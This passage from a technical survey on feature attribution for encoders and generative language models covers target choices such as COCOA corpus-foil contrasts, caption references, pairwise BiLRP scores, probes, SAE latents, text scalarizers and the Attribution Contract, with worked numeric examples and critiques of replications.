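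Their appendix gives numbers for variational autoencoders trained on MNIST. For one model, masking 5% of the pixels moved the representation by 0.58 on average, 10% by 2.84, 20% by 15.96 and 50% by 28.35. Masking more than 50% left the shift unchanged. We should expect this plateau when most of the image is already black, so it isn't evidence that the scores identified unimportant pixels. The slow start also differs from the sharp early rise in the original experiment.

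The replications also cover the experiment on disentangled autoencoders from the previous section. Pariza and colleagues got the same result at first. They then added a training penalty that favours smooth maps, and the maps of different coordinates became less correlated as β rose. So the overlap that Crabbé and van der Schaar found is not inevitable. Langezaal and colleagues agree with Crabbé and van der Schaar that stronger disentanglement doesn't separate the maps. But they used five models per setting instead of 20, and their correlations varied widely and differed considerably from the originals.

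### Comparing encoders trained on different tasks

The inner-product scores can be used to compare encoders because they don't depend on how an encoder's axes are rotated. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained four encoders with the same architecture on MNIST. Three were parts of autoencoders, one each for reconstructing an image, removing noise from it and filling in hidden pixels (inpainting), and the fourth was part of a digit classifier. They computed a Gradient SHAP map of every test image for each encoder and correlated the maps across encoders. The table gives their average correlations over five runs next to the averages from the replications.

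| Encoders compared | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Pariza and colleagues | Langezaal and colleagues | Langezaal and colleagues, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and denoising | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Reconstruction and inpainting | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Denoising and inpainting | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Reconstruction and classification | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
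| Denoising and classification | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Inpainting and classification | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The first three columns agree closely, so the measurement is reproducible. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that different training tasks don't produce interchangeable representations. They add that the correlations are similar to those between the places where two people look in the same picture.

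To support that conclusion, they would need to compare two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting points, which they don't report doing. If the maps from those encoders also correlated at about 0.4, the differences in the table would have nothing to do with the task. The black background pixels also equal the baseline, so they score zero for every encoder, which can raise the correlation between maps that differ on the digit.

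Two encoders can also produce different maps while storing the same information. In the example, doubling the second coordinate changes the inner-product scores from (4, 4, 5) to (−2, 16, 11), even though a later layer can undo the doubling.

Another problem, visible in the last column, is that the attribution method changes which encoders look alike. Under Gradient SHAP, the inpainting encoder agrees least with the others. Under Integrated Gradients, it agrees well with the other two autoencoders, and the classifier agrees least. Langezaal and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients partly because its average correlation is higher, but greater agreement between different encoders doesn't make a method more accurate.

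### What similarity to the original can answer

Both methods explain the similarity between an input and its own altered copies, apparently because this target needs no label. One objection is that people usually ask why a model chose a class, or why two images ended up close together, rather than why an image resembles itself.

The objection is only partly right for image search. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets a doctor submit a CT scan of a liver and find similar scans in a database. The system has no predicted class to explain, and its results depend entirely on the representation. The doctor needs to know whether the encoder relies on the liver, because networks for medical images sometimes rely on irrelevant marks and artefacts. The paper uses RELAX to examine this.

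A map of similarity to the original can show which regions didn't affect the search. If hiding a region leaves the scan's representation unchanged, it also leaves the scan's similarity to every other scan unchanged, so that region can't have affected the results. But hiding a region may change the representation a lot without changing which scans come first.

The method therefore suits general questions about an encoder, such as whether it uses the background or whether encoders trained with two different methods rely on different parts of an image. It works less well when the input contains several things and the user cares about one of them. In the photograph of two birds, the supervised and SwAV encoders responded to both, and a single map can't separate what each bird contributed. A doctor who asks why the system returned a particular scan needs a target that compares the query with that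 scan, and a user with a group of examples in mind can compare the input with the whole group.

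## Using reference examples, captions or a probe in place of the missing label

Contrastive corpus attribution (COCOA), introduced by Lin and colleagues, uses a comparison with reference examples as the target. The user supplies a corpus, which is a set of examples that share some property, and a foil, which is a set of examples to contrast them with. COCOA then explains how much more the input resembles the corpus than the foil. For example, a set of X-rays with bone abnormalities can stand in for the label "abnormal", even if the encoder has no output with that name.

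### Corpus minus foil

Let s be the cosine similarity from the previous section. For an altered input x̃, the target is

g(x̃) = mean of s(f(x̃), f(c)) over the corpus − mean of s(f(x̃), f(v)) over the foil,

where c is a corpus example and v is a foil example. Every term is an inner product with the same vector, f(x̃) scaled to length 1, so we can combine the references first:

g(x̃) = ⟨f(x̃)/‖f(x̃)‖, u⟩, with u = c̄ − v̄.

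Here c̄ and v̄ are the averages of the corpus and foil representations, after each representation is scaled to length 1. The target is therefore a projection onto one fixed direction, u, which runs from the foil's average to the corpus's average. The user computes u once, so the attribution takes no longer with 100 corpus images than with one.

Suppose we use plain inner products to simplify the arithmetic, and that in the three-feature example the average corpus representation is (0, 4) and the average foil representation is (3, 0). Then u = (−3, 4). The features' arrows are (2, −1), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and their inner products with u give the scores (−10, 8, 1). Feature 2 now scores highest and feature 1 lowest, although they tied when the target was similarity to the original input, with scores of (4, 4, 5). The new ranking is also the reverse of the ranking for the first coordinate, where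 the scores were (2, 0, 1).

In this form, adding the same vector to every representation no longer changes the scores, because the vector appears in both averages and cancels.

Plain gradients also work with the cosine form, because the contrast usually has no maximum at the original input. With corpus and foil directions of (0, 1) and (1, 0), gradient times input gives (−0.747, 0.640, 0.107), which ranks the features in the same order as before.

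Lin and colleagues prove that, because only the averages matter, the target for a corpus with several subgroups is the average of the subgroups' targets, weighted by size. If 80 of 100 dog photographs show Labradors, those photographs get 80% of the weight in the corpus part of the target.

### Tests on three encoders

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on two models trained without labels, SimCLR on ImageNet photographs and SimSiam on CIFAR-10. They also tested it on the second-to-last layer of a classifier that separates normal from abnormal X-rays in the MURA dataset. Each corpus contained 100 training images of one class, and each foil contained 1,500 random training images.

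To check a map, they started with a blurred copy of the image and restored the pixels in order of attribution, highest first. As they did so, they recorded the probability that a linear classifier on top of the representation assigned to the corpus's class. Higher values in this insertion test mean that the top pixels raised the probability sooner. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients, first for images from the corpus's class and then for images from other classes.

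| Target | SimCLR, same class | SimSiam, same class | MURA, same class | SimCLR, other class | SimSiam, other class | MURA, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.631 | 0.0004 | 0.061 | 0.394 |
| Similarity to the original minus foil | 0.377 | 0.401 | 0.690 | 0.0003 | 0.062 | 0.354 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.377 | 0.355 | 0.653 | 0.0011 | 0.094 | 0.609 |
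| COCOA | 0.422 | 0.386 | 0.807 | 0.0017 | 0.099 | 0.647 |
| Random order | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.0005 | 0.070 | 0.406 |

When the image belongs to the corpus's class, similarity to the original image is a reasonable substitute, and on SimSiam it beats COCOA, 0.403 to 0.386. But COCOA did best on all three encoders when Lin and colleagues used RISE or Gradient SHAP as the attribution method instead.

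The larger differences appear when the corpus comes from another class, for example when a user asks what in a normal X-ray looks abnormal. On MURA, COCOA scores 0.647, while similarity to the original scores 0.394, slightly below the 0.406 for random order. The low similarity score makes sense because the pixels that keep a normal X-ray similar to itself are mostly evidence that it is normal. On ImageNet, COCOA's result is more than three times the random one but still only 0.17%. The map may find the most church-like pixels in a photograph of a dog, but the classifier still gives "church" a very low score.

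The linear classifier is also a direction in the same representation space, so the test somewhat favours COCOA. A later section covers this kind of circularity.

COCOA needs little data. Lin and colleagues report that one corpus image can be enough for good results, that results are similar from 20 images upwards, and that foil sizes between 100 and 5,000 made no apparent difference. They also derive that, for representations without negative values, a foil set of at least about 1,060 images keeps the error in the target below 0.05 with 99% probability. This guarantee covers one input at a time, not all the altered copies that an attribution method uses.

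A corpus of one image also answers the doctor's question about a single search result. Lin and colleagues used an original photograph as the corpus and explained altered copies of it, with random images as the foil. For a springer spaniel, the maps highlighted the dog's face in every copy the classifier labeled correctly. When the photograph was rotated 90 degrees, the classifier predicted "llama" and the map highlighted the body instead. This suggests that the face carries the class information, though the evidence is only a few pictures.

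### Captions as references

With some encoders, the user can describe the corpus in words. CLIP, for example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. The corpus can be a single sentence, such as "This is a photo of a zebra", and the foil can be another sentence or a list of sentences. The captions' representations replace those of the reference images, and the rest of the method stays the same.

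Lin and colleagues tried this on a few photographs, using RISE with 20,000 masks. When they used captions for the other CIFAR-100 classes as the foil, the maps for one picture highlighted either the bicycle or the car, depending on the corpus caption. They could also use a single foil caption to ask for a bee rather than a flower, or for a mountain rather than clouds. Maps of similarity to the original spread over several objects in most of the pictures. These examples are only illustrations, since Lin and colleagues did not measure how often the maps were right.

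The foil also helps because all the captions begin with the same words, and CLIP's text representations don't line up perfectly with its image representations. Subtracting the foil, a second caption, cancels whatever the two captions' representations have in common, including part of this mismatch.

A caption requires no data, but it works only if training linked its words to visual features. The text encoder returns a representation for any sentence, even one about a rare disease absent from its training data. The resulting map will still have a brightest region, which a user could mistake for the disease.

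### Choosing the foil

Every foil in the size experiment was a random sample of the training images, so we can learn little from that experiment about foils with different content. In the table, the corpus stays at (0, 4) and only the foil changes.

| Foil | Direction u | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 4) | (−4, 8, 4) |
| (3, 0) | (−3, 4) | (−10, 8, 1) |
| (−2, 4) | (2, 0) | (4, 0, 2) |

With the last foil, feature 1 moves from last place to first. This foil matches the corpus in the second coordinate, so only the first coordinate can separate them.

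Attribution with a random foil shows what makes the input look like the corpus's class rather than like the rest of the dataset. Suppose a share p of the foil belongs to that class, whose average is m₁, and the average of all other classes is m₂. Then u = m₁ − (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₂) = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₂). The overlap shortens u without changing its direction. On MURA, which has only two classes, a random foil should therefore give nearly the same ranking as a foil of normal X-rays.

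Sometimes no neutral reference exists. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) study location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into a representation. To see which parts of an image match its location, they adapted CLIP Surgery, a heat-map method that uses an empty caption to estimate noise. Every location is a real place, so they had no equivalent of an empty caption. They used the north pole instead, because most of the training sets contain few or no images from there, and they call this choice a heuristic.

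The encoder returns a representation for the pole despite having little training data nearby, so that representation may not be neutral. If it resembled the representation of Siberia more than that of Bali, the correction would affect maps for Siberia differently from maps for Bali. The maps plausibly highlight landmarks and street signs in ordinary photographs, and roads and shorelines in satellite images, but this doesn't show how much they depend on the pole. A user who wants to know what separates Paris from Amsterdam could use Amsterdam as the reference instead.

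Any difference between the corpus and the foil becomes part of u. If the abnormal X-rays come from one hospital and the normal ones from another, the map may highlight the hospital's markings. The best foil therefore matches the corpus in everything except the property of interest. When several foils seem reasonable, a user can compute a map for each and trust only the regions highlighted in every map.

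Lin and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA can't explain a corpus if the encoder has learned nothing about it. The two averages will still differ by chance, so u won't be exactly zero, and a map rescaled for display will look as orderly as any other. The length of u can help detect this problem. If the corpus and foil are random samples of sizes n and m from the same distribution, the expected squared length of u is V(1/n + 1/m), where V is the average squared distance of a representation from the mean. With 100 corpus images and 1,500 foil images, chance alone gives a length of about 0.10√V, and with 20 corpus images it gives about 0.23√V. Users can estimate the chance length directly by shuffling the images between the two groups and recomputing u. If the contrast is real, the original u should be clearly longer than the shuffled ones. This check is useless for a corpus of one image, because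 a single image always lies some distance from the average.

### Matching the parts of two inputs

When the reference is fixed, one score per feature is enough. But a doctor comparing two scans may also want to know which part of one matches which part of the other. Both inputs then need explaining, and their features contribute to the similarity in pairs.

Let a = (1, 2, 1) be the usual input and let b = (0, 2, 1) be a second input, whose representation is (1, 3). The inner product of the two representations is 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9. We split it up by taking the inner product of each arrow of a with each arrow of b.

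| | b, feature 1 | b, feature 2 | b, feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, feature 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| a, feature 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| a, feature 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The row totals are the ordinary scores for a when b is fixed, and the column totals are the scores for b when a is fixed. These totals don't determine the entries, which are the scores for pairs. Suppose a caption mentions a dog and a ball, and the photograph shows both. A model that matches "dog" with the dog and "ball" with the ball can produce the same totals as a model that matches them the wrong way round, so only the pair scores distinguish the two.

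*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) derives this kind of table for linear encoders and extends it to deep networks with a method called BiLRP. BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output's value back through the network one layer at a time. It runs LRP on both inputs for every coordinate of the representation, multiplies the two maps pair by pair, and sums the results over the coordinates. An encoder with 512 coordinates needs 1,024 runs. To save time, Eberle and colleagues add a layer that reduces the number of coordinates. They used BiLRP to inspect a model that compares historical astronomical tables.

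*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) instead extends Integrated Gradients to models that run two texts through the same encoder and compare the results. It averages the encoder's Jacobian along a path from a reference text to each real text, then combines the two averages into a score for every pair of words. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that both methods multiply two Jacobian-like matrices but compute them differently.

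The pair scores add up to

f(a, b) − f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, b) + f(r_a, r_b),

where f is now the similarity of two texts and r_a and r_b are reference texts made of filler tokens. The total equals the similarity itself only if the terms with references are zero. To ensure this, Möller and colleagues subtracted the reference's representation from every other one, replaced cosine similarity with the inner product, and fine-tuned the model. Their best adjusted model correlated slightly less well with the benchmark's similarity ratings, at 0.859 instead of 0.876. The loss is small, but the scores explain the adjusted model and not the original.

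In one example, the model correctly related "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. Showing only the largest entries in such a table can mislead. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring it below 5 points.

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) apply the approach to CLIP without changing the model, accepting that the scores only approximately add up to the similarity. A user can get a heat map for any word in the caption by adding up the scores for its pairs. On photographs from the COCO dataset, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the box around the named object in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best alternative.

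Their results also show that a caption can be an unreliable reference. In a CLIP model trained on LAION, the share of attribution inside the object's box averaged 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. Small objects get a smaller share even from a random map, so size may explain part of this gap. But fine-tuning the same model on COCO raised the share of highest-scoring patches inside the box from 63.3% to 83.2% across all classes. The attribution method hadn't changed, so much of the weakness was in the encoder. In about half of the worst cases, the picture showed objects that often appear together, as in bathrooms or on baseball fields, so a map for one object may highlight something that usually appears with it, such as snow for "snowboard".

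A newer method, FIxLIP, hides parts of both the image and the caption instead of using gradients. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, 2025) fit a model that predicts the similarity from single features and pairs of features, including pairs within the image or within the caption. Because CLIP encodes the two inputs separately, 100 masked images and 100 masked captions give 10,000 similarities from only 200 encodings. The output is large, with 25,425 pairs for an image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens. They report that methods using pairs outperform single-feature methods on COCO and ImageNet.

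### Linear probes and concept vectors

When labelled examples are available, a user can train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier whose input is the representation. The target is the probe's logit, ⟨w, f(x̃)⟩ + b, and the labels determine what it means. The weights w are also called a concept vector. If training gave w = (−3, 4) in the example, the scores would be (−10, 8, 1), the same as with COCOA.

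COCOA with plain inner products is therefore a probe whose weights are the difference between the two groups' average representations. A trained probe can do better when the groups overlap, because it can give less weight to directions in which both vary widely. But it usually needs more examples, including some held out for testing.

Lin and colleagues contrast their method with TCAV, an earlier method that also defines concepts in representation space. TCAV tests whether a classifier's output for a class depends on a concept. Attribution with a probe as the target instead identifies which parts of one input move its representation towards the concept.

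Probes can mislead badly when the encoder never learned the concept, because training still finds a direction that fits the labels. In a space with 512 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any 513 points in general position, whatever their labels. A probe trained on 200 images can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on random labels, and its attributions would look normal. If the probe's accuracy on new examples is no better than chance, its output doesn't track the concept and isn't worth explaining.

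A probe can be accurate on new examples and still detect a different property from the intended one. For example, a probe for pneumonia could score well by relying on a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays, as long as the test images come from the same hospitals. An attribution map that highlights the corner of the image, where the mark is printed, would reveal this.

### Cluster scores

When there are no labels, an input's cluster assignment can serve as the target. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) rewrites clustering models as neural networks so that attribution methods can explain why an input belongs to its cluster.

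The common k-means method assigns each input to the nearest cluster centre. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) describes a network that expresses this assignment as a score, and applies it to financial data. The network compares the chosen cluster with each of the others and returns the smallest margin, which is positive if the input belongs to the chosen cluster.

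Suppose the example has two clusters with centres at (3, 0) and (0, 4). The squared distances from (3, 2) are 4 and 13, so the input belongs to the first cluster by a margin of 9. The squared length of the representation cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a linear function with weights 2 × ((3, 0) − (0, 4)) = (6, −8). Gradient times input gives (20, −16, −2). These are the COCOA scores multiplied by −2, because the cluster centred at (3, 0) is now the corpus and the other is the foil.

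With more clusters, the foil is the nearest competing cluster. The user has to decide whether to keep it fixed, as with a classifier's runner-up class.

This approach requires a collection of unlabelled examples and time to look through a cluster and work out what its members share. Users can go wrong in that last step. K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if the representations form no groups, in which case the score reflects a meaningless boundary. If the encoder never learned to detect fractures, no cluster will correspond to them, but a user who expects one may name a cluster "fractures" because it contains several. Clustering again from different starting points, or on half of the data, shows whether the cluster is stable.

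### Sparse-autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions and describes each representation using only a few of them. *SAGE* (2025) gives the usual formula for its encoder, which in the notation used here is

a = ReLU(W(h − b₀) + b₁),

where h is the representation, W contains the learned directions, and b₀ and b₁ are constants. A decoder rebuilds h from a, and a penalty during training keeps most entries of a at zero. Researchers call these entries features or latents, and the second name avoids confusion with the features of the input. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, calls such an entry interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept.

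To explain one latent, the user takes its value as the target and runs attribution through both the SAE and the original encoder. The ReLU causes a problem when the latent is inactive. For example, a latent with the direction (−3, 4) and no constants has a value of −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it, so gradients and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline give every feature a score of zero. Using the value before the ReLU as the target gives the scores (−10, 8, 1), which explain why the latent is inactive.

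Researchers usually infer what a latent means from the examples that activate it most. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that these examples show when a latent is active but don't establish which inputs cause the activity. In one image from *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), a latent named "Despair" was most active at a patch of background floor, but attribution traced the activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. This can happen because a vision transformer mixes information between patches, so the most active patch may contain little of the input that caused the activity.

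A user can also explain several latents together. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) scores each latent's importance, then carries those scores back to the input words. If the attribution method is linear and the scores are fixed, this is the same as explaining a weighted sum of the latents in one run.

Training an SAE takes far more data than a corpus or a probe does, but the data need no labels. Betti and colleagues trained theirs on sets of 100,000 locations. Some latents had a clear meaning, such as rainforest in the Amazon basin or desert in Australia. Others mixed several things, and one responded to both a wedding canopy and a dance scene in the Middle East. When Betti and colleagues ranked latents by how similar their activating images look, some of the top ten responded to faults in satellite images of Greenland, so a latent can be consistent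 without representing anything of interest.

If the encoder never learned a concept, the SAE shouldn't contain a latent for it. This makes an SAE safer than a probe, which always returns a direction, but the user may still settle for the nearest latent and give it the missing concept's name. A missing latent also doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the concept. For GeoCLIP, one of the location encoders, the SAE reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the variation in the representations, and no latent can explain the rest.

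Explaining what activates a latent also doesn't show how the latent affects the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single latents and compared the change in the output with predictions from gradients and linear probes. Among cases with any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97%, and linear probes in only 17–35%. Someone who picks a latent because it correlates with a behaviour may therefore get a good explanation of a latent that has little influence on that behaviour, or the opposite influence.

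## Choosing the target for generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it returns a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so each logit corresponds to a known token, unlike the coordinates of a representation. But users usually want to know why a model gave a particular answer or summary, and no single logit represents a whole text, so they have to build the target from the scores of many tokens or from the text itself.

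### One token or a whole span

The simplest target is the log-probability of one token, log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and y₁…yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already written. This works when the answer is a single token, such as "Paris" in "The capital is Paris". It works less well when the model splits a name into two tokens. The second half is almost certain once the model has written the first, so its attribution goes mostly to the first half rather than to the question.

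For a longer answer, the user can add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The sum of the answer tokens' log probabilities is the log probability that the model writes exactly that answer. To compute it for an altered prompt, the user runs the model on that prompt followed by the original answer, without generating anything new, and reads off the probability of each answer token.

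Another option is to explain every token separately and average the maps. For a signed method that is linear in the target, this gives the same scores as explaining the average log-probability. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) relies on this property to add up the maps from a SHAP tool that returns one map per output token. The equivalence no longer holds if the user first takes absolute values or rescales each map to the same total. After rescaling, the map for a comma that the model would have written anyway counts as much as the map for the key word of the answer.

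The summed log-probability favours inputs that affect many tokens. Suppose a 50-token answer contains one token that states a date. Removing the instruction "write formally" lowers the log-probability of 30 tokens by 0.2 each, or 6 in total. Removing the sentence that contains the date lowers only the date token's log-probability, by 4, so the instruction ranks above the sentence. For a user who cares about the date, the log-probability of that token alone is a better target.

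Log-probabilities also depend on the exact wording. Suppose a model gives "He died" a probability of 60% and "He passed away" 30%, and removing a phrase from the prompt swaps these probabilities. The log-probability of "He died" falls by about 0.69, so the phrase gets credit for the answer, although the two sentences, which mean the same thing, still have a combined probability of 90%. Adding the two probabilities before taking the logarithm would solve this, but a long answer has too many paraphrases to list.

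### Comparing the original output with a new one

The user can let the model write a new answer to the altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer, instead of scoring the original answer on the altered prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for any function that turns the output into a number. Similarity scalarizers need only the text, so they also work for commercial models that don't return probabilities.

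Monteiro Paes and colleagues test several ways to compare the original answer with the new one. One is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts, and another is BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens. BARTScore is the average log-probability that a second language model assigns to the tokens of the original answer, given the new one. The last measure is the log-odds that the new answer follows from the original, computed by a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

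All of these can treat a paraphrase as the same answer, but they can also miss differences in meaning. "The scan shows a tumour" and "The scan shows no tumour" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. The last scalarizer should detect the negation but can miss lost detail. "He died" follows from "He died in Rome in 1994", so a new answer without the place and date can still get a high score. Checking that each answer follows from the other, an option Monteiro Paes and colleagues include, fixes this.

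Generating a new answer can also miss effects that are too small to change the text. Suppose the outputs 3 and 2 in the three-feature example are the logits of two words, and the model always writes the word with the higher logit. Hiding feature 1 changes the logits to (1, 3), so the model writes the second word. Hiding feature 2 or 3 leaves the first word in place. If the similarity is 1 for the same word and 0 for a different one, occlusion gives the scores (1, 0, 0). With the log-probability of the first word as the target, the scores are (1.81, −0.26, 0), and the negative score shows that feature 2 made the word less likely. The similarity target can't give a negative score, because no new answer is more similar to the original than the original itself.

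Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the scalarizers on a model that summarises news articles and one that answers questions about a paragraph. The rankings from BERTScore and a close relative of BARTScore had an average correlation of 0.75 for the summaries and 0.83 for the answers. The rankings from the log-probability were clearly different from those of all the similarity measures.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked text from the articles and measured the effect on the summary using log-probability, BERTScore and BARTScore. Maps usually did best when tested with the same measure used to make them. Maps for the log-probability did well in all three tests, so the researchers recommend using log-probability whenever a model returns probabilities. When it doesn't, their results suggest that BERTScore is the closest substitute.

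In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more respondents thought the BERTScore maps explained a summary faithfully than thought the log-probability maps did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures perception. Readers can see that a highlighted phrase matches the summary, but they can't see whether the model used it.

### The Attribution Contract

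Generated text raises another question, because each token the model writes becomes an input to the next step. The user has to decide whether these tokens can receive attribution. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, a single-author preprint from the company Guide Labs, proposes that users state five things with every attribution, which together form its contract:

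1. the score, such as a logit or log-probability
2. what stays fixed
3. the output being explained
4. the process that generates the output
5. the features that can receive attribution.

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The table shows three contracts for this translation. In all three, the model generates the French from left to right.

| Question | Score | What stays fixed | Features that can receive attribution |
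|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier tokens helped predict "noir"? | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt tokens helped predict "noir", given the words before it? | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt |
| Which prompt tokens explain the whole translation? | Log-probability of the French sentence | The French sentence | Prompt |

Under the first contract, most of the attribution falls on "Le chien est", because these words make an adjective such as "noir" likely. Under the second, most of it falls on "black", and both attributions are correct.

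Fixed tokens stay in the model's input, but the attribution method doesn't alter them. With Integrated Gradients, the baseline contains their real embeddings, so they score exactly zero. The scores for the prompt then add up to the prompt's effect given those tokens, not its total effect.

The contract is a checklist that leaves the choice of question to the user. Its first three entries largely define the target function, and the fifth decides which inputs the method varies. The fourth matters for models that don't generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model, for example, starts with blanks and fills them in over several stages. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a user could ask which prompt words led to "Paris", or at which stage the model chose "Paris" over other capitals. For the second question the features are stages, so removing words can't test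 the answer.

### Testing the contract on short answers

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The model answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset in at most 16 tokens each, and Nguyen explained the answer tokens using Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. The table shows how closely the rankings of the prompt tokens agreed when one choice changed.

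| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Generated tokens eligible and generated tokens fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The lowest agreement is between the log-probability and the probability. Plain gradients would rank the tokens identically for these two scores (see the section on choosing the score), so the difference comes from the path that Integrated Gradients follows.

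Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. On 60 of the questions, Nguyen compared the sum of the attributions with the actual change in the logit. The median gap was 121% of the change with 50 steps along the path and 47% with 200. The router switches subnetworks along the path, and each switch causes a jump in the output that gradients don't capture. Keeping the routing from the original input reduced the gaps to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Separating this error from the effect of the target score would require measuring how well two runs on the same target score agree when they use different numbers of steps.

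The rankings were still informative. They beat random rankings for 91% of the explained tokens in deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked tokens first, and for 78% in insertion tests.

Nguyen also measured where the attribution went when every earlier token was eligible. By absolute value, 29% went to the model's own generated tokens, 25% to the question and 10% to the system prompt. The remaining 36% went to the tokens that format the conversation, much of it to the marker at the start of the text.

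The 29% describes which tokens helped predict the next one, but the model wrote its own earlier tokens in response to the prompt. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from such a figure that the model relied more on its own words than on the question. In the translation, "Le chien est" can receive most of the attribution for "noir" even though the English sentence determined every French word.

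The mistake matters when a developer investigates a false statement in a summary. If the attribution falls mostly on earlier words of the summary, the developer may conclude that the source document played no part and change how the model generates text. If the developer instead held those words fixed and attributed the statement only to the document, the map might highlight a misleading sentence in the source.

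The second map is also limited because it keeps the summary's earlier sentences fixed. If the false statement follows from an error two sentences earlier, the map won't show how the source led to that error, so the developer would need to explain it as well.

The prompt's and the generated text's shares would probably change with the length of the answer. In an answer of at most 16 tokens, the model has few of its own words to draw on, but in a long report the generated text could easily have a larger share than the prompt.

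### Explaining the whole next-token distribution

Sometimes no single next token is the right one to explain. For example, a translator could begin the same sentence with several different words, and the logit of one gives little information about the others. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) propose two targets for the whole distribution of next-token probabilities.

Liu and colleagues start from the last hidden state h, the vector that the model multiplies by a matrix W to get its logits, z = Wh. Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of h with respect to the embedding of input token i. For a fixed direction v, the score of token i is the length of vᵀJᵢ, which measures how far a small change to the token's embedding can move h along v. This score is the length of a plain gradient with vᵀh as the target. If v is the row of W for a given token, the target is that token's logit, and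 they call the result Semantic Scope. Because the scores are lengths, they cannot distinguish tokens that support a prediction from tokens that oppose it, whatever the choice of v.

*Fisher Scope* looks for the direction that changes the probabilities most. A natural measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions. Its gradient is zero at the original input, as the section on whole representations showed, so Liu and colleagues use the second-order term of its expansion.

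If the logits change by ε, the divergence is

KL = log Σₖ exp(zₖ + εₖ) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − Σₖ pₖεₖ.

To first order, the difference between the two logarithms is Σₖ pₖεₖ, which cancels the last term. What remains for small changes is

KL ≈ ½ [Σₖ pₖεₖ² − (Σₖ pₖεₖ)²].

This is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It is zero when all logits rise equally, so the measure doesn't have the shift problem.

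A small change δ to the embedding of token i moves h by about Jᵢδ and the logits by about WJᵢδ. Substituting this for ε gives

KL ≈ ½ (Jᵢδ)ᵀ F (Jᵢδ), with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how strongly the probabilities react to movement along each one. Averaged over random changes δ of the same small length, the divergence is proportional to

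Σₖ λₖ ‖uₖᵀJᵢ‖².

Fisher Scope keeps only the first direction, so the score of token i is ‖u₁ᵀJᵢ‖. The target is u₁ᵀh with u₁ fixed. Like the contrast between a corpus and a foil, this is a projection onto one direction. Fisher Scope needs one gradient computation, instead of the r needed to keep r directions.

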